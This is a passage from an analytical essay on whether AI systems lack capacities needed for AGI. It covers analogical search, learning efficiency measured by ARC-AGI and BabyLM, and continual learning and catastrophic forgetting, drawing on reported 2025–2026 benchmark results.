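AI systems can also search with text embeddings, a common method in which a program computes a long list of numbers for each passage so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. Embeddings reflect the similarity in meaning between "divide" and "split", which the counts in MAC/FAC don't. But they also reflect a passage's subject, so they are likely to place the doctor's problem near other texts about cancer. Even if the general's story ranked in the top one percent of a million passages, nearly 10,000 could rank ahead of it, and a system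 that read only the first hundred would not reach it.

A developer could improve the odds by asking a language model to rewrite the problem in abstract terms before searching. The doctor's problem would become one in which a strong force has to reach a central target, but each route can bear only a weak force. If the library stored a similar summary of the general's story, the two summaries might end up close together. However, the summary has to be abstract to the right degree. One of Gick and Holyoak's participants decided that the general had succeeded because he had new information, so perhaps the doctor needed some too. That analogy is too general to be useful, because it would match many unrelated stories and doesn't suggest a treatment.

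A model can also answer from its weights, without searching a library. The words of the problem make it more likely to produce words that accompanied similar problems in training. This works well for published analogies, such as the comparison between a brain and a computer. *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* (2025) gives that example and argues that the model is relying on a known analogy, not on a deep understanding of brains or computers. The paper doesn't test this, but the worry is reasonable, and it also applies to the radiation problem, which is in many textbooks. The useful analogy for a discovery is often one that nobody has written down, so the model can't have learned it directly. The model might still make the connection if it represents the two cases in similar ways, and *The Curious Case of Analogies* found that models sometimes represent analogous stories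 similarly.

Finally, a system can propose many connections and check each one, if it can reliably tell good ideas from bad ones. Goedecke, a software engineer who writes about AI, doubts that such a system deserves credit for insight. Nobody would call a random number generator a mathematician because it finds primes when connected to a program that recognises them.

I don't think the comparison carries over to difficult problems.

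A random number near a million has about a one-in-14 chance of being prime, but a random string of symbols is almost never a proof of an open conjecture. A model that produces a valid proof once in a thousand attempts has therefore ruled out nearly all possible strings before anyone checks its output.

### When a model has to choose the analogy

Few experiments have tested models on anything beyond mapping. Puranam and colleagues came closer in 2025, when they compared GPT-4 with 199 master's students at a business school. Everyone saw two stories and had to solve two business problems. One story was a version of the radiation problem that included the solution, and it matched a problem about operations and supply chains. The other was about survivorship bias, the mistake of drawing conclusions only from the cases that lasted long enough to be seen. Each story was useful for only one of the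 problems. Some participants got a hint that an analogy might help, but it didn't say which story to use.

GPT-4 solved the problems more often than the students did, but it was worse at matching stories to problems. It almost never missed a relevant analogy, but it often also claimed to have used a wrong one. The students rarely chose a wrong analogy but often failed to notice the right one. In engineering terms, GPT-4 had high recall and low precision. If ten problems each have one useful story, a system that suggests 20 stories, including all ten useful ones, has 100 percent recall and 50 percent precision. Someone who suggests only four stories, all of them useful, has 40 percent recall and 100 percent precision.

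Puranam and colleagues conclude that models are good at generating analogies and people are better at judging them. Their evidence that models generate analogies well is limited, because choosing between two stories that the experimenter has just supplied is much easier than finding one among a million memories. The radiation problem was also probably in GPT-4's training data. GPT-4 solved more problems than people did but matched them less well, so it must sometimes have reached the answer without the analogy. A correct answer alone is therefore poor evidence of analogical search. GPT-4 dates from 2023, and newer models may be better at judging analogies.

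A stronger test would copy the design of the radiation experiments. Researchers could invent a principle that appears in no published text, hide a story that illustrates it among thousands of others in a model's notes, and later give the model a problem that the principle solves. Some runs would omit the story, and some would include a hint. If the story helped only when the model got the hint, the model could map the story onto the problem but not find it by searching. To tell whether people or models are better at this, researchers would need to give people the same task with the same notes.

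### Daydreaming

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has asked why language models seem never to have made a major breakthrough or had an unexpected insight. A person who had memorised even a fraction of what a model has read would presumably keep noticing connections that specialists had missed. In *LLM Daydreaming*, Gwern suggests two possible explanations. One is that a model's weights are fixed, so it can't build on what it discovers. The other is that a model thinks only when somebody gives it a task, whereas people's minds wander, and ideas come to them in the shower or years later.

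Gwern proposes to give models something similar. A program would pick two facts at random from a store and ask a model to look for a connection that isn't obvious. A second model would judge whether the result was new, coherent and useful. The program would add the best results to the store, where each could be paired with another fact. This would also reduce the need to search for combinations of three, since a useful pair would already be stored as a single item. Gwern offers the loop as an illustration and doesn't claim to know that brains work like this.

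Checking every pair would be expensive. If the models use 1,000 tokens on each pair, at the earlier illustrative price of $10 per million tokens, each pair costs one cent, and all the pairs among a million facts cost $5 billion. Gwern guesses, from the human example, that daydreaming might make a model's work up to 20 times more expensive, and expects that few ordinary users would pay for it. A company might, if it could use the ideas to train smaller, cheaper models. Restricting the search to facts that look relevant would save money, but it might also miss the distant connections the search is meant to find.

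Judging the results may be harder than paying for them. Suppose one pair in a million leads to a valuable idea, so that there are 500,000 to find. If the second model recognises all of them but also approves one percent of the worthless ideas, it will approve about five billion worthless ones, and only about one approved idea in 10,000 will be valuable. Gwern answers that judging is usually easier than creating, as it is easier to laugh at a pun than to think of one. That is a good reason for optimism about mathematics, where a computer can check a proof, but a weaker one in biology, where testing an idea may take months in a laboratory. Gwern also recognises that the system could wrongly approve its own ideas, and asks whether someone outside it should review them before they go into the store.

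Researchers could test the proposal by giving one system a daydreaming loop and another the same amount of computing to spend on direct questions. Both systems would use only papers published before a certain date. Experts could then rate the ideas without knowing which system had produced them, and check whether later papers confirmed any. If the daydreaming system's ideas were no better, the lack of background thinking would be a poor explanation for the lack of insights.

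Patel's question is harder to test because it depends on how many insights a model ought to have had. If a model found one important connection by itself, that would show that models can find them, but not that they do so as often as their knowledge should allow. No human has read as much as a language model, so there is no obvious rate to compare it with. People may also take credit for ideas that a model gave them, or ignore a good idea because it came with many bad ones.

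### How far a trained model can reach

The AI safety researcher Tsvi Benson-Tilsen makes a stronger claim in *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk*. He accepts that language models can combine concepts in new ways and draw new conclusions from them. But he thinks their concepts are fixed and incomplete, and don't change to fit new contexts as people's do. He therefore thinks a trained model can't recognise or use new analogies beyond a certain limit, which he says is "well within what humans can do". He doesn't expect more training of the present kind to remove the limit, because models would still need far more data than people to form a new concept.

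A limit is easy to accept, since people have one too. The disagreement is about where it lies, which the essay does not measure. The radiation experiments suggest that the answer depends on which people he has in mind. Most students failed to notice a useful story they had read minutes before, so a model could be well short of the best scientists but ahead of the typical adult. His claim also covers using an analogy once somebody has pointed it out, which the students did very well. If models could not use a new analogy even after a hint, that would support his claim better than a failure to find it.

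His claim would be hard to defend if models could regularly use, and sometimes find, analogies that first appeared after their training ended and that most experts found surprising. Researchers could test this by taking such analogies from recent papers, giving a model only the problem, and checking whether it suggests the same source or an equally good one. If the strongest current models repeatedly failed on analogies that ordinary adults find easy, that would support his claim.

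He could respond to any success by saying that the analogy was "in the data" because the training text contained something similar. He concedes that "in the data" is vague. To make the test fair, he and his critics would have to agree beforehand how similar a text has to be to count.

### Discoveries made with AI

In his interview with The MIT Press Reader, Holyoak says that no AI has yet produced the "initial analogical spark". He means noticing, unprompted, that a known case can help explain a new problem in a way that advances knowledge. Several announcements from 2026 seem to challenge this claim. Whether they do depends on how distant the ideas were, who connected them, and how many attempts it took.

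In the FrontierMath run on open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, AI solved 2 of 68, or about three percent, within a fixed budget. Mathematicians had not solved these problems either. This result is more informative than a list of successes because it includes the failures and limits the amount of trial and error. Erdős had supplied the questions, so the system had to search for a method but not for a problem worth solving. The score doesn't show how the two solutions worked. A proof that borrowed an idea from a remote branch of mathematics would be evidence of analogical search, but one that pushed a standard technique through a long calculation nobody had bothered to finish would not.

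With *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (October 2026), OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. Many come with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and OpenAI warns that the others could contain errors. If even a few of the results are both correct and important, Patel can no longer say that models have produced no breakthroughs, at least in mathematics. The results would still not settle whether the model is good at finding distant connections, because Lean checks only whether a proof is valid, not whether its main idea was surprising. A mathematician who knows the field would have to read the proof, identify the step that made it work, and find out whether anyone had suggested it before.

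The number 722 is also hard to interpret without the number of attempts. If the model tried 1,000 problems, it is extraordinarily good at finding proofs, but if it made a hundred million attempts and Lean rejected nearly all of them, the result depended much more on Lean's checking. Either way, the method suits mathematics unusually well because checking a proof takes little compute.

A dispute over an enzyme system shows how hard it can be to establish who made a connection. Anthropic said in September 2026 that Claude had helped discover the system, which it called novel, as Reuters reported in *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system*. But a group in Copenhagen says it had studied the system for four years and shared its findings with Claude, according to *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* in The New York Times. If those findings already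 contained the central idea, Claude did not find it by searching what it knew. Claude may still have drawn a conclusion that the researchers had missed, which would be useful but closer to mapping, since people had supplied the material. A full record of what the group told Claude and what Claude added would be much better evidence than either side's summary.

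## Learning new tasks and retaining what was learned

A scientist who notices a useful analogy can remember it and build on it later. She can also learn enough about an unfamiliar field to use the analogy without reading everything written about that field. Forecasters who doubt that AGI is close often say that AI systems can do neither, and they tend to call both failures a lack of "learning". But since 2025, AI systems have improved much more at some kinds of learning than at others.

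### A game learned and forgotten

Suppose Tomas visits a friend, who starts playing an unfamiliar board game with him without explaining it. After three captures, Tomas works out that a player takes a piece by trapping it between two others. After an hour and six games, he is beating his friend. The next morning he remembers nothing about the game and would have to learn it again.

Tomas inferred a rule from a few examples. He also acquired a skill, which took more than knowing the rule, since someone can know how captures work and still lose every game. His sample efficiency was high, meaning he needed little practice. But he didn't retain the skill, so he failed at continual learning, which requires keeping knowledge and skills as well as acquiring them.

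A program that needed ten million games to reach Tomas's standard, and then played that well forever, would have poor sample efficiency but excellent retention. Someone learning German might grasp a grammar rule from three sentences but need months of practice before she can use it in conversation.

It is hard to say how much practice Tomas had. He is 40 and has played dozens of board games, so the six games were only the last part of the experience he used. A language model that learns the game from six examples in its context window has already trained on trillions of words. Comparing the two requires deciding how much of this earlier experience to count.

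### Intelligence as efficient learning

The AI researcher François Chollet built a definition of intelligence around this problem in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He defines it as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills over some range of tasks. In rough outline,

intelligence ≈ skill gained on new tasks / (built-in knowledge + experience)

with more credit for tasks that differ more from what the system has met before. Skill alone is poor evidence of intelligence on this view, because a developer can buy almost any amount of it with enough data or enough hand-written rules. If two systems start with the same knowledge and get the same practice, the one that ends up more skilled is the more intelligent.

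To apply the definition fairly, a tester has to know what knowledge people start with. Chollet relies on a theory from developmental psychology called Core Knowledge. It holds that people are born with a basic sense of number and space, and that they expect objects to hold together and continue to exist, and some things to pursue goals. He argues that a fair test should draw only on this knowledge, so it should contain no words, arrows or other learned symbols.

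Chollet offers this as a useful definition, not as the only correct one. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* warns that a test built on it may measure aptitude for one class of abstract puzzle rather than general intelligence. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) provides some evidence for this worry. It reports competitive results on Chollet's puzzles from networks with only seven million weights and no earlier training, which are plainly not general.

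### The three ARC-AGI tests

Chollet released the first of these tests, ARC-AGI-1, in 2019. The solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. Every puzzle has its own rule, and people take about 30 seconds on average, so the test mainly measures the ability to infer a rule from a few examples. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a report by the foundation that runs the tests, the winner of the first competition in 2020 solved about 20 percent of the puzzles by searching through combinations of hand-written operations. In 2024 the best competition entries passed 50 percent, with the help of programs that kept training during the test.

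ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025. It has the same format, but a rule may involve several steps or depend on what a shape stands for, and people need about five minutes per puzzle. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) reports that the designers also tried to exclude puzzles that a blind search could solve. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 3.0 percent in May 2025. By OpenAI's own figures, GPT-6 Astra scored 95.0 percent in September 2026.

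Some of that rise may be due to practice on similar puzzles. A developer can have a model invent puzzles, solve them, check the answers and train on the successful solutions, millions of times. *ARC-AGI-3* argues that something like this has happened, by accident or on purpose. When the testers gave Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think a puzzle made of numbers, its reasoning referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta. ARC-AGI uses those colours for those numbers, but the prompt had mentioned neither the colours nor the test. Solving a puzzle after practising on a million similar ones shows skill, but it doesn't show an ability to learn from little data.

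ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of 135 small games on a 64-by-64 grid. The player has to work out each game without instructions, and later levels build on what the player learned in earlier ones. This task is much closer to what Tomas did in his hour with the board game.

The score depends on how many actions a player needs. For each level that an AI system completes,

score = (human actions / AI actions)²

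where the human figure comes from the middle of the range among people who finished the level. A system that needs twice as many actions as people gets 25 percent, and one that needs ten times as many would get 1 percent. Later levels also count for more, and the formula gives only limited extra credit for beating people. Since the testers stop a run at about five times the human number, a system that slowly finished every level would still score around 4 percent.

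When the test came out, the best score was 0.50 percent, by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, so the strongest models failed to finish most levels. (The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported 0.25 percent for the same model, under an earlier scoring rule with a stricter human baseline.) Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16 percent in July. In September, Astra scored 62.7 percent with the standard harness, the software that connects a model to the test, and 99.9 percent with a harness that uses OpenAI's tools for managing context.

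ARC Prize says that people can solve 100 percent of the games, meaning that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it. A typical person could still score below 100. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the published logs that the average human tester scored 48 percent on the public games. OpenAI has an interest in making the human standard look low, but the estimate is believable because many testers gave up or wasted moves. By that estimate, Astra outscored the average tester even with the standard harness, though it played the private games, which are harder than the public ones.

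### Remembering within a game

OpenAI looked into the harness because its earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had done surprisingly badly, and found two problems. The harness threw away the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again with only a list of past moves and some short notes. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters, so the model lost the record of its early moves too.

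OpenAI then ran the public games with two settings from its own products: one retains the model's reasoning between moves, and the other, called compaction, summarises old material when the context window fills up. The model's score rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, and it produced about a sixth as many tokens. The exact figures need some caution because OpenAI ran the test itself, on games that anybody can study. But Chollet accepted the main point, saying in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* that general settings available to every customer are fair, while software built to solve the test is not.

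ARC Prize now publishes results for both kinds of harness. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives Astra's scores at each level of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks before it acts:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | OpenAI's context management |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
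| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra with no reasoning and good memory beat Astra with maximum reasoning and poor memory by 34 points. Oddly, Astra also did worse on the standard harness with a little reasoning than with none. This is possibly because a model with reasoning turned off does its thinking in its visible reply, which the standard harness keeps. With reasoning turned on, the model does some of that thinking in private text, which the harness loses.

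So a large part of what looked like an inability to learn was an inability to remember the last few minutes. ARC Prize also found that, on games Astra solved with both memory setups, the runs with better memory used 49 percent fewer tokens and were more than three times as fast.

Other developers report even larger gains from changing the harness, but these are harder to interpret. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, by Zeng, Wang and colleagues, describes software that makes a model write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what happens in the game, and plan with it. Strands Agents, a project that makes such software, claims 99.95 percent for Opus 5. ARC Prize has not verified the result from Zeng and colleagues, and their harness gives the model a method for learning games as well as a memory. In another case, researchers did much of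 the learning for the model by writing a strategy for a few particular games. With that strategy, Opus 4.6 went from 0 to 97.1 percent on a variant of one game and stayed at 0 on another.

This caution applies less to Astra's result, because OpenAI's context management contains no advice about the games. Astra also used 51.7 percent fewer actions per level than the human baseline on average. ARC Prize says it had expected AI systems to still need more exploration than people even after they could solve the games. However, the score counts only actions, so a model can do any amount of thinking before each move. The 99.9 percent run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 each, while ARC Prize paid its human testers around $13 per game attempted, before bonuses.

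Neither harness tests whether Astra would retain anything from a game the next day. The better one preserves what Astra worked out during a single game, but nothing in the result suggests that playing 55 games changed Astra's weights. Astra has matched Tomas's performance in his first hour, but the test can't show whether it would do any better than he did the next morning.

### How earlier models went wrong

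A few months before Astra, ARC Prize reviewed 160 recorded attempts by two weaker models. Its analysis, *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, reports that the models scored 0.43 and 0.18 percent and describes three common kinds of failure.

The most common failure was noticing what an action did without working out what it was for. In one game, Opus 4.7 discovered by its fourth move that one button rotated a container, and by its sixth that another poured paint. It never combined the two facts into the required plan of turning the container the right way and then pouring.

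Both models also mistook new games for well-known ones, including Tetris and Pong. GPT-5.5, for example, treated a game about combining keys as if it were Breakout. These are failures of analogical search. The models retrieved a game that looked similar on the surface, as people often do, and then wasted moves applying its rules.

In the third kind of failure, a model won a level without understanding why. Opus 4.7 finished the first level of one game in 37 actions while wrongly believing that a click teleported its character. This mistake happened not to matter on the first level. The second level required the player to push shapes into place, but the model kept clicking until it ran out of moves.

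ARC Prize took these as signs that the models could not form a theory of a new game and revise it. Opus 4.7 settled on a wrong theory too quickly, while GPT-5.5 often described the right idea and then moved on to others. But ARC Prize used the standard harness, and OpenAI's later findings suggest another cause for some of this. A model that loses its reasoning after every move will keep reopening questions it has already answered. The mistaken teleporting theory is harder to blame on forgetting, because the model remembered it. Coding assistants also did the first round of the analysis before a person checked it, and the GPT-5.5 replays came from a special mode that made the model explain itself.

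### How many words a learner needs

The ARC-AGI games take minutes, so they can't show how much experience a system needs for a skill that takes people years. Language is the skill that researchers have compared most carefully. According to Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge*, children are exposed to between two and seven million words a year, and to fewer than 100 million by the age of 13. Meta's Llama 2, a language model from 2023, trained on two trillion tokens. At three-quarters of a word per token,

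1.5 trillion / 100 million = 15,000

so it had at least 15,000 times as much text as a 13-year-old. A child who heard seven million words a year would need more than 200,000 years to catch up.

The two quantities don't measure quite the same thing. A child also sees what people are talking about, gets answers to her questions and, if Chollet is right, starts with some useful expectations about the world. But Llama 2 learned facts about law, chemistry and programming that no 13-year-old knows, which must account for some of the extra text.

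The BabyLM Challenge, a yearly competition that began in 2023, tests how well a model can learn language from about as many words as a child hears. Models train on at most 100 million words in the main version and ten million in a smaller one. The organisers then test the models' grammar, largely with pairs of sentences such as "The dogs bark" and "The dogs barks". A model is right if it gives the correct sentence the higher probability.

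In 2023, the winning model scored 74 out of 100 overall, against 71 for Llama 2. That is an impressive result for a model with a tiny fraction of the data, but the lead depends on one test. The scores were:

| | Winner, 100 million words | Llama 2, 2 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Main grammar test | 85 | 84 |
| Extra grammar test | 77 | 75 |
| Language understanding | 78 | 84 |
| Preference for grammatical rules | 47 | 26 |

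The last test gives a model examples that fit two rules, and measures whether it prefers the rule about grammar to a superficial one, such as whether the word "the" appears. This test makes up a fifth of the total score. The winner led Llama 2 by three points overall, but about four points of its advantage came from this test, so Llama 2 would have been slightly ahead without it. On the language understanding tests, the small models also got extra training for each task, because the organisers found that their baseline models often did no better than guessing without it.

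The small models are also trained on the same words many times. Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026), in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax learning*, observe that a model that goes through 100 million words ten times has processed a billion, whereas a child hears each sentence once. Early entrants could repeat the data as often as they liked, but the organisers later set a limit of about ten passes, partly because they found that entries that used more computing tended to do better. Bazin and colleagues also object that the training text is often unlike what children hear. In one winner's training text, only about a tenth of the words were speech addressed to children. They conclude that models trained on realistic amounts of data generally still fall short of people on grammar.

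The BabyLM competition has so far produced little evidence that models would catch up if they could see and interact as children do. Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues (2026) report in *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* that no entry trained with images beat the organisers' baselines, and that no entry that learned by interacting with another model beat the best text-only entries. Few teams tried either method, so better techniques may exist. The paper also reports that small models rarely acquire the ability to learn from examples in their context window. Large models do acquire it, and this may be one benefit of training on much more text.

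The results suggest that a machine can learn most of English grammar from about as many words as a child encounters, but nobody has shown that this is enough for the broad competence of a large model. The results also come from small models that university teams could afford to train, so they don't establish an upper limit on what a well-funded laboratory might achieve.

### Broad knowledge and quick adaptation

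Current AI systems can look very strong on some tasks and very weak on others. One explanation, from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, is that they are high in crystallised ability and lower in fluid ability. In his view, they make up for a limited ability to solve new problems with enormous knowledge and good rules of thumb for particular fields.

He thinks this misleads people because the two abilities usually go together in humans. A person has limited time to study and forgets much of what she reads, so someone who knows a lot about medicine, law and physics is probably also very good at learning. A model can train for the equivalent of thousands of human lifetimes. When it answers like an expert in all three fields, people credit it with the fluid ability that a human would have needed to learn them.

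Greenblatt also divides fluid ability into adapting within a task and learning efficiently over weeks or months. He considers AI systems relatively better at the first. Astra's games fit this view because they show quick adaptation to unfamiliar rules, though they provide no evidence about longer learning. They also suggest that any remaining weakness in short-term adaptation is smaller than it looked in early 2026, at least in closed games with fixed rules.

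A rival explanation is that models do badly at long tasks, such as spending a week rebuilding a program, because they have never practised them. Their training consists of predicting text and solving many fairly short problems. Greenblatt answers that people can get by without such practice. Someone who had only done day-long school projects would struggle with a year-long project at first, but would probably learn from the project itself and finish it. Both explanations could be partly right. Training models on longer tasks should fix the problem generally if they lack practice, but if they lack fluid ability, it should help with similar tasks and do much less for unfamiliar ones.

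*ARC-AGI-3* makes the related claim that reasoning models do well only where they have plenty of knowledge and where something can check their answers during training. It adds that human reasoning is not tied to knowledge in this way. That exaggerates the difference between humans and models, since a chess master reasons better about chess than about contract law.

Greenblatt expects AI systems to automate AI research before they match people in fluid ability, and then to help close that gap, so he doesn't conclude that powerful AI is far away.

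### Why new training erases old knowledge

A model that kept training while people used it might retain what it learned. The main obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network loses old abilities when it trains on something new. Researchers first saw this in very small networks more than 35 years ago, according to *Teaching AI to learn*, an article in the online AI publication Transformer.

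A network with only two weights is enough to show how it happens. Suppose that

output = a × (first input) + b × (second input)

and that a and b are both 5. The network has learned that when both inputs are 1, the answer is 10. Now it has to learn that when the inputs are 1 and 0, the answer is 1. Training lowers a from 5 to 1. It leaves b alone, because an input of 0 means that b has no effect on the new answer. The network now gets the new task right, but its answer to the old one has fallen from 10 to 6.

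The weights a = 1 and b = 9 suit both tasks. Training on the new task alone won't produce them, but training on a mixture of both tasks will. Developers do the same with real models by mixing old material with new. This works, but it becomes expensive when the old material is a large part of the internet.

Brains seem to avoid the problem by dividing learning between two systems. The hippocampus, deep in the brain, stores new memories quickly and mostly separately, while the cortex changes slowly. People still forget things, but learning Spanish rarely makes them forget their French.

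Developers also have good reasons to keep a model's weights fixed once it is in use. If every conversation changed the weights, malicious users could teach the model to insult people, and well-meaning ones could gradually undo its earlier training.

GPT-5's weights were fixed, so it could not store what it learned in a conversation. It therefore scored zero for memory storage in the tests by Hendrycks and colleagues, who gave no credit for workarounds.

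### Long contexts, notes and changed weights

If Tomas were a machine, a long context window would let him keep a complete record of his six games in view, and saved notes would let him read a summary the next morning. Changing his weights would come closest to what happens when a person gets better at something.

Long contexts keep the most detail, but they fill up. An employee who reads for four hours a day at 240 words per minute reads 57,600 words a day, or about 77,000 tokens, which would fill a million-token window in 13 working days. Compaction postpones the problem by replacing old material with a summary. The summary will leave some things out, and the model has to choose what to keep before it is given the next task.

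Notes can last indefinitely, but they suit facts better than skills. *Transformer* compares a model that relies on them to the hero of the film *Memento*, who can't form new memories and tattoos clues on his body. Tomas can write down how captures work, but the feel for a good position that he picked up over six games is harder to put in a note. He would also need to find the right note at the right time, which is another search problem.

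Notes can do more than this comparison suggests. During its games, Astra invented a compact, algebra-like notation for recording where objects were, how they behaved and what it planned to do next. When another harness let it run code, it wrote small programs for particular games, including one that predicted how guards would move. Such a program stores a skill as well as a fact, and another copy of the model could use it a year later. But this works best for skills that a program can carry out.

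Weight updates are the least mature of the three. In low-rank adaptation, a common method, developers keep the original weights fixed and train a small set of extra ones. This protects old knowledge and takes little compute, but Transformer reports that it suits small adjustments better than large new skills. Google's experimental Titans design keeps the main model fixed and adds a small memory module that updates its own weights during use when it receives surprising input.

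A more radical method is for a model to edit some of its own weights directly, without ordinary training. In November 2026, Jiajun Fan, Ge Liu and colleagues claimed in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* that a model with 27 billion weights improved itself this way. They gave the model its own weights, its marked answers to mathematics problems and the ability to test its changes. Its best edit raised its accuracy on new problems from 57.2 to 63.8 percent.

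The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) reports that the model withdrew its edit to its own weights in five of eight sessions under the main procedure. The smaller models in the same family made no edit or damaged themselves, and the newspaper found no independent replication. The most important limit is that the model did not learn continually, because every session started again from the original weights and the gains never added up.

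Commercial systems released in 2026 seem to rely mainly on contexts and notes. Astra has its retained reasoning and compaction. Meta's Muse Wonder, released in October, has a context window of a million tokens and a feature called Active Memory that keeps information about a user from one conversation to the next, according to SC Media's *Meta releases new AI models, Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full*. Active Memory could store the fact that a user has a peanut allergy, but the announcement gives no evidence that the model gets better at a user's job over several months, which is much harder.

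### Whether continual learning is a main bottleneck

Dwarkesh Patel argued in 2025 that the lack of continual learning is a "huge huge problem", and that developers would not solve it within a few years. Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, later agreed on Patel's podcast. The argument is that employees become more valuable as they learn on the job. A new accountant may be less useful than a language model on her first day, but after six months she knows which clients pay late, which of her mistakes annoyed her manager and how to avoid them. A model with fixed weights retains little from earlier work beyond what is in its notes.

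People at Anthropic have been more optimistic. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in August 2025 that the company had some evidence that continual learning was "not as difficult as it seems". Sholto Douglas, a researcher there, predicted that somebody would solve it "in a satisfying way" in 2026. Neither gave a test, so it is hard to say what would count as a solution. Astra supports Douglas's prediction if better notes and summaries are enough, but if the model itself must keep improving at whatever it does, the public evidence from 2026 is mostly research prototypes.

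Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, thinks the debate distracts from an easier solution. He expects that larger systems with more context will become indistinguishable from continual learners, without any special method. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz makes a weaker claim, that models could transform the world even if they never learned continually. Mowshowitz could be right even if Patel is right about AGI as defined by cognitive abilities.

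The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argues that Lambert's route isn't enough, because a model that learns by imitation can't become a true continual learner. Suppose a model has to imitate a chess program that starts as a beginner and improves over a million games. Imitating the first game is easy, but to imitate the millionth, the model needs what the program learned from all the earlier games, and the only general way to get that is to do the same learning. A model with fixed weights would have to do all of that learning inside its context window, using only what it can write down or work out from the text there.

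Astra's games show that a model with fixed weights can do some real learning, since it discovered rules that nobody had told it. But a game lasts for minutes or hours, and a summary can hold most of what there is to know about it. Byrnes's argument is stronger for learning that continues for months, in which each new idea depends on many earlier ones and a summary would have to leave most of them out. It is weaker against systems that do more than imitate. Developers already train models by rewarding correct answers, which can take them beyond anything in their training text, and a system like Titans changes some of its weights during use. Changing weights during use avoids Byrnes's objection, but developers then have to deal with catastrophic forgetting.

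## Whether a missing capacity delays AGI

Patel's argument starts from a weakness in current systems and ends with a claim about how long AGI will take. Most arguments from missing capacities rest on the same four premises, though people often state only the second:

1. AGI requires a capacity C.
2. Current systems lack C.
3. Present methods will not supply C as they improve.
4. Finding a method that does will take a long time.

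If all four premises are true, AGI is far away. But a forecaster who gives each premise an 80 percent chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, should give all four together only about a 41 percent chance (0.8⁴). Rejecting the argument for one capacity doesn't show that AGI is near, since the lack of some other capacity may still delay it.

Whether a missing capacity C delays AGI depends largely on what counts as a "present method". If it means training a larger version of the same model, present methods will plausibly leave C missing, but every change to the training recipe is then a new method, and developers find those every year or two. If it means anything that trains a neural network, a new method might take decades to find, but few people can be confident that one is necessary. An argument that uses the narrow meaning in one premise and the broad meaning in the next will look stronger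 than it is.

### Speed, analogies and continual learning

The argument that a missing capacity delays AGI fails for execution speed. AGI needs some speed, because a system that took a week to write each reply couldn't hold a conversation. But language models already write faster than people, and ordinary engineering should help with the tasks where GPT-5 was slow.

The argument that a lack of analogical search delays AGI is mostly untested. Ordinary adults are poor at analogical search, so a cognitive definition of AGI requires little of it, though an impact definition may require much more. Hardly anyone has measured whether current systems are worse at it than people. Benson-Tilsen thinks models are limited in how they use new analogies, which would support the premise about present methods, but he has not measured this limit. Gwern's daydreaming loop also runs on ordinary language models,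 so if it worked, the remedy would depend more on money than on new ideas.

Continual learning is the strongest candidate for a missing capacity that could delay AGI. Most jobs, and nearly all research, build on months of experience, and no developer has publicly shown a system that keeps getting better at a job for that long. People disagree about whether longer contexts and better notes will be enough, and about how long a real solution would take if they aren't. Khoja and Hiscott sort future advances into ordinary engineering, "standard breakthroughs" on the scale of the first reasoning models, and "paradigm shifts" on the scale of the pretrained Transformer, the network design behind modern language models. They think continual learning needs a standard breakthrough, and that ordinary engineering can probably close GPT-5's other gaps. On their view, the first three premises are true of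 continual learning but the fourth is probably false.

### When another ability can take its place

A substitute for a missing capacity defeats the argument for delay only if it still works on tasks of the size that matters for AGI. For a barrister with a poor memory, excellent notes may be as good as a strong one in a two-day trial. In a two-year fraud case with 400,000 pages of evidence, she also has to remember what is worth looking up, and the notes may no longer be enough. Long context windows have the same weakness as a substitute for long-term memory.

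People depend on substitutes too. *LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux*, an essay from 2024, gives the example of seven-dimensional noughts and crosses. The rules are simple, but almost nobody could play it in their head without long training or a tool. It would be odd to require an AI system to manage without tools on tasks where people need them.

Under an economic or impact definition of AGI, whatever substitutes for a missing capacity doesn't have to resemble anything a person does. A system with little insight might make up for this by checking a million attempts, so its lack of insight could matter little in mathematics but a great deal in medicine, where checking is slow.

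### When a test fails a system for another reason

A low score on a test may not show that a system lacks the capacity the test is meant to measure. Khoja and Hiscott report that leading models in 2025 did worse than most people on Raven's Progressive Matrices, in which the solver picks the missing shape in a pattern. Given written descriptions of the same puzzles, the models scored 15 to 40 points higher and beat most people. An engineer also found that models did much worse on ARC-AGI puzzles when he enlarged the grids without changing the logic. A person would hardly notice the difference, but the model has to process a much longer input.

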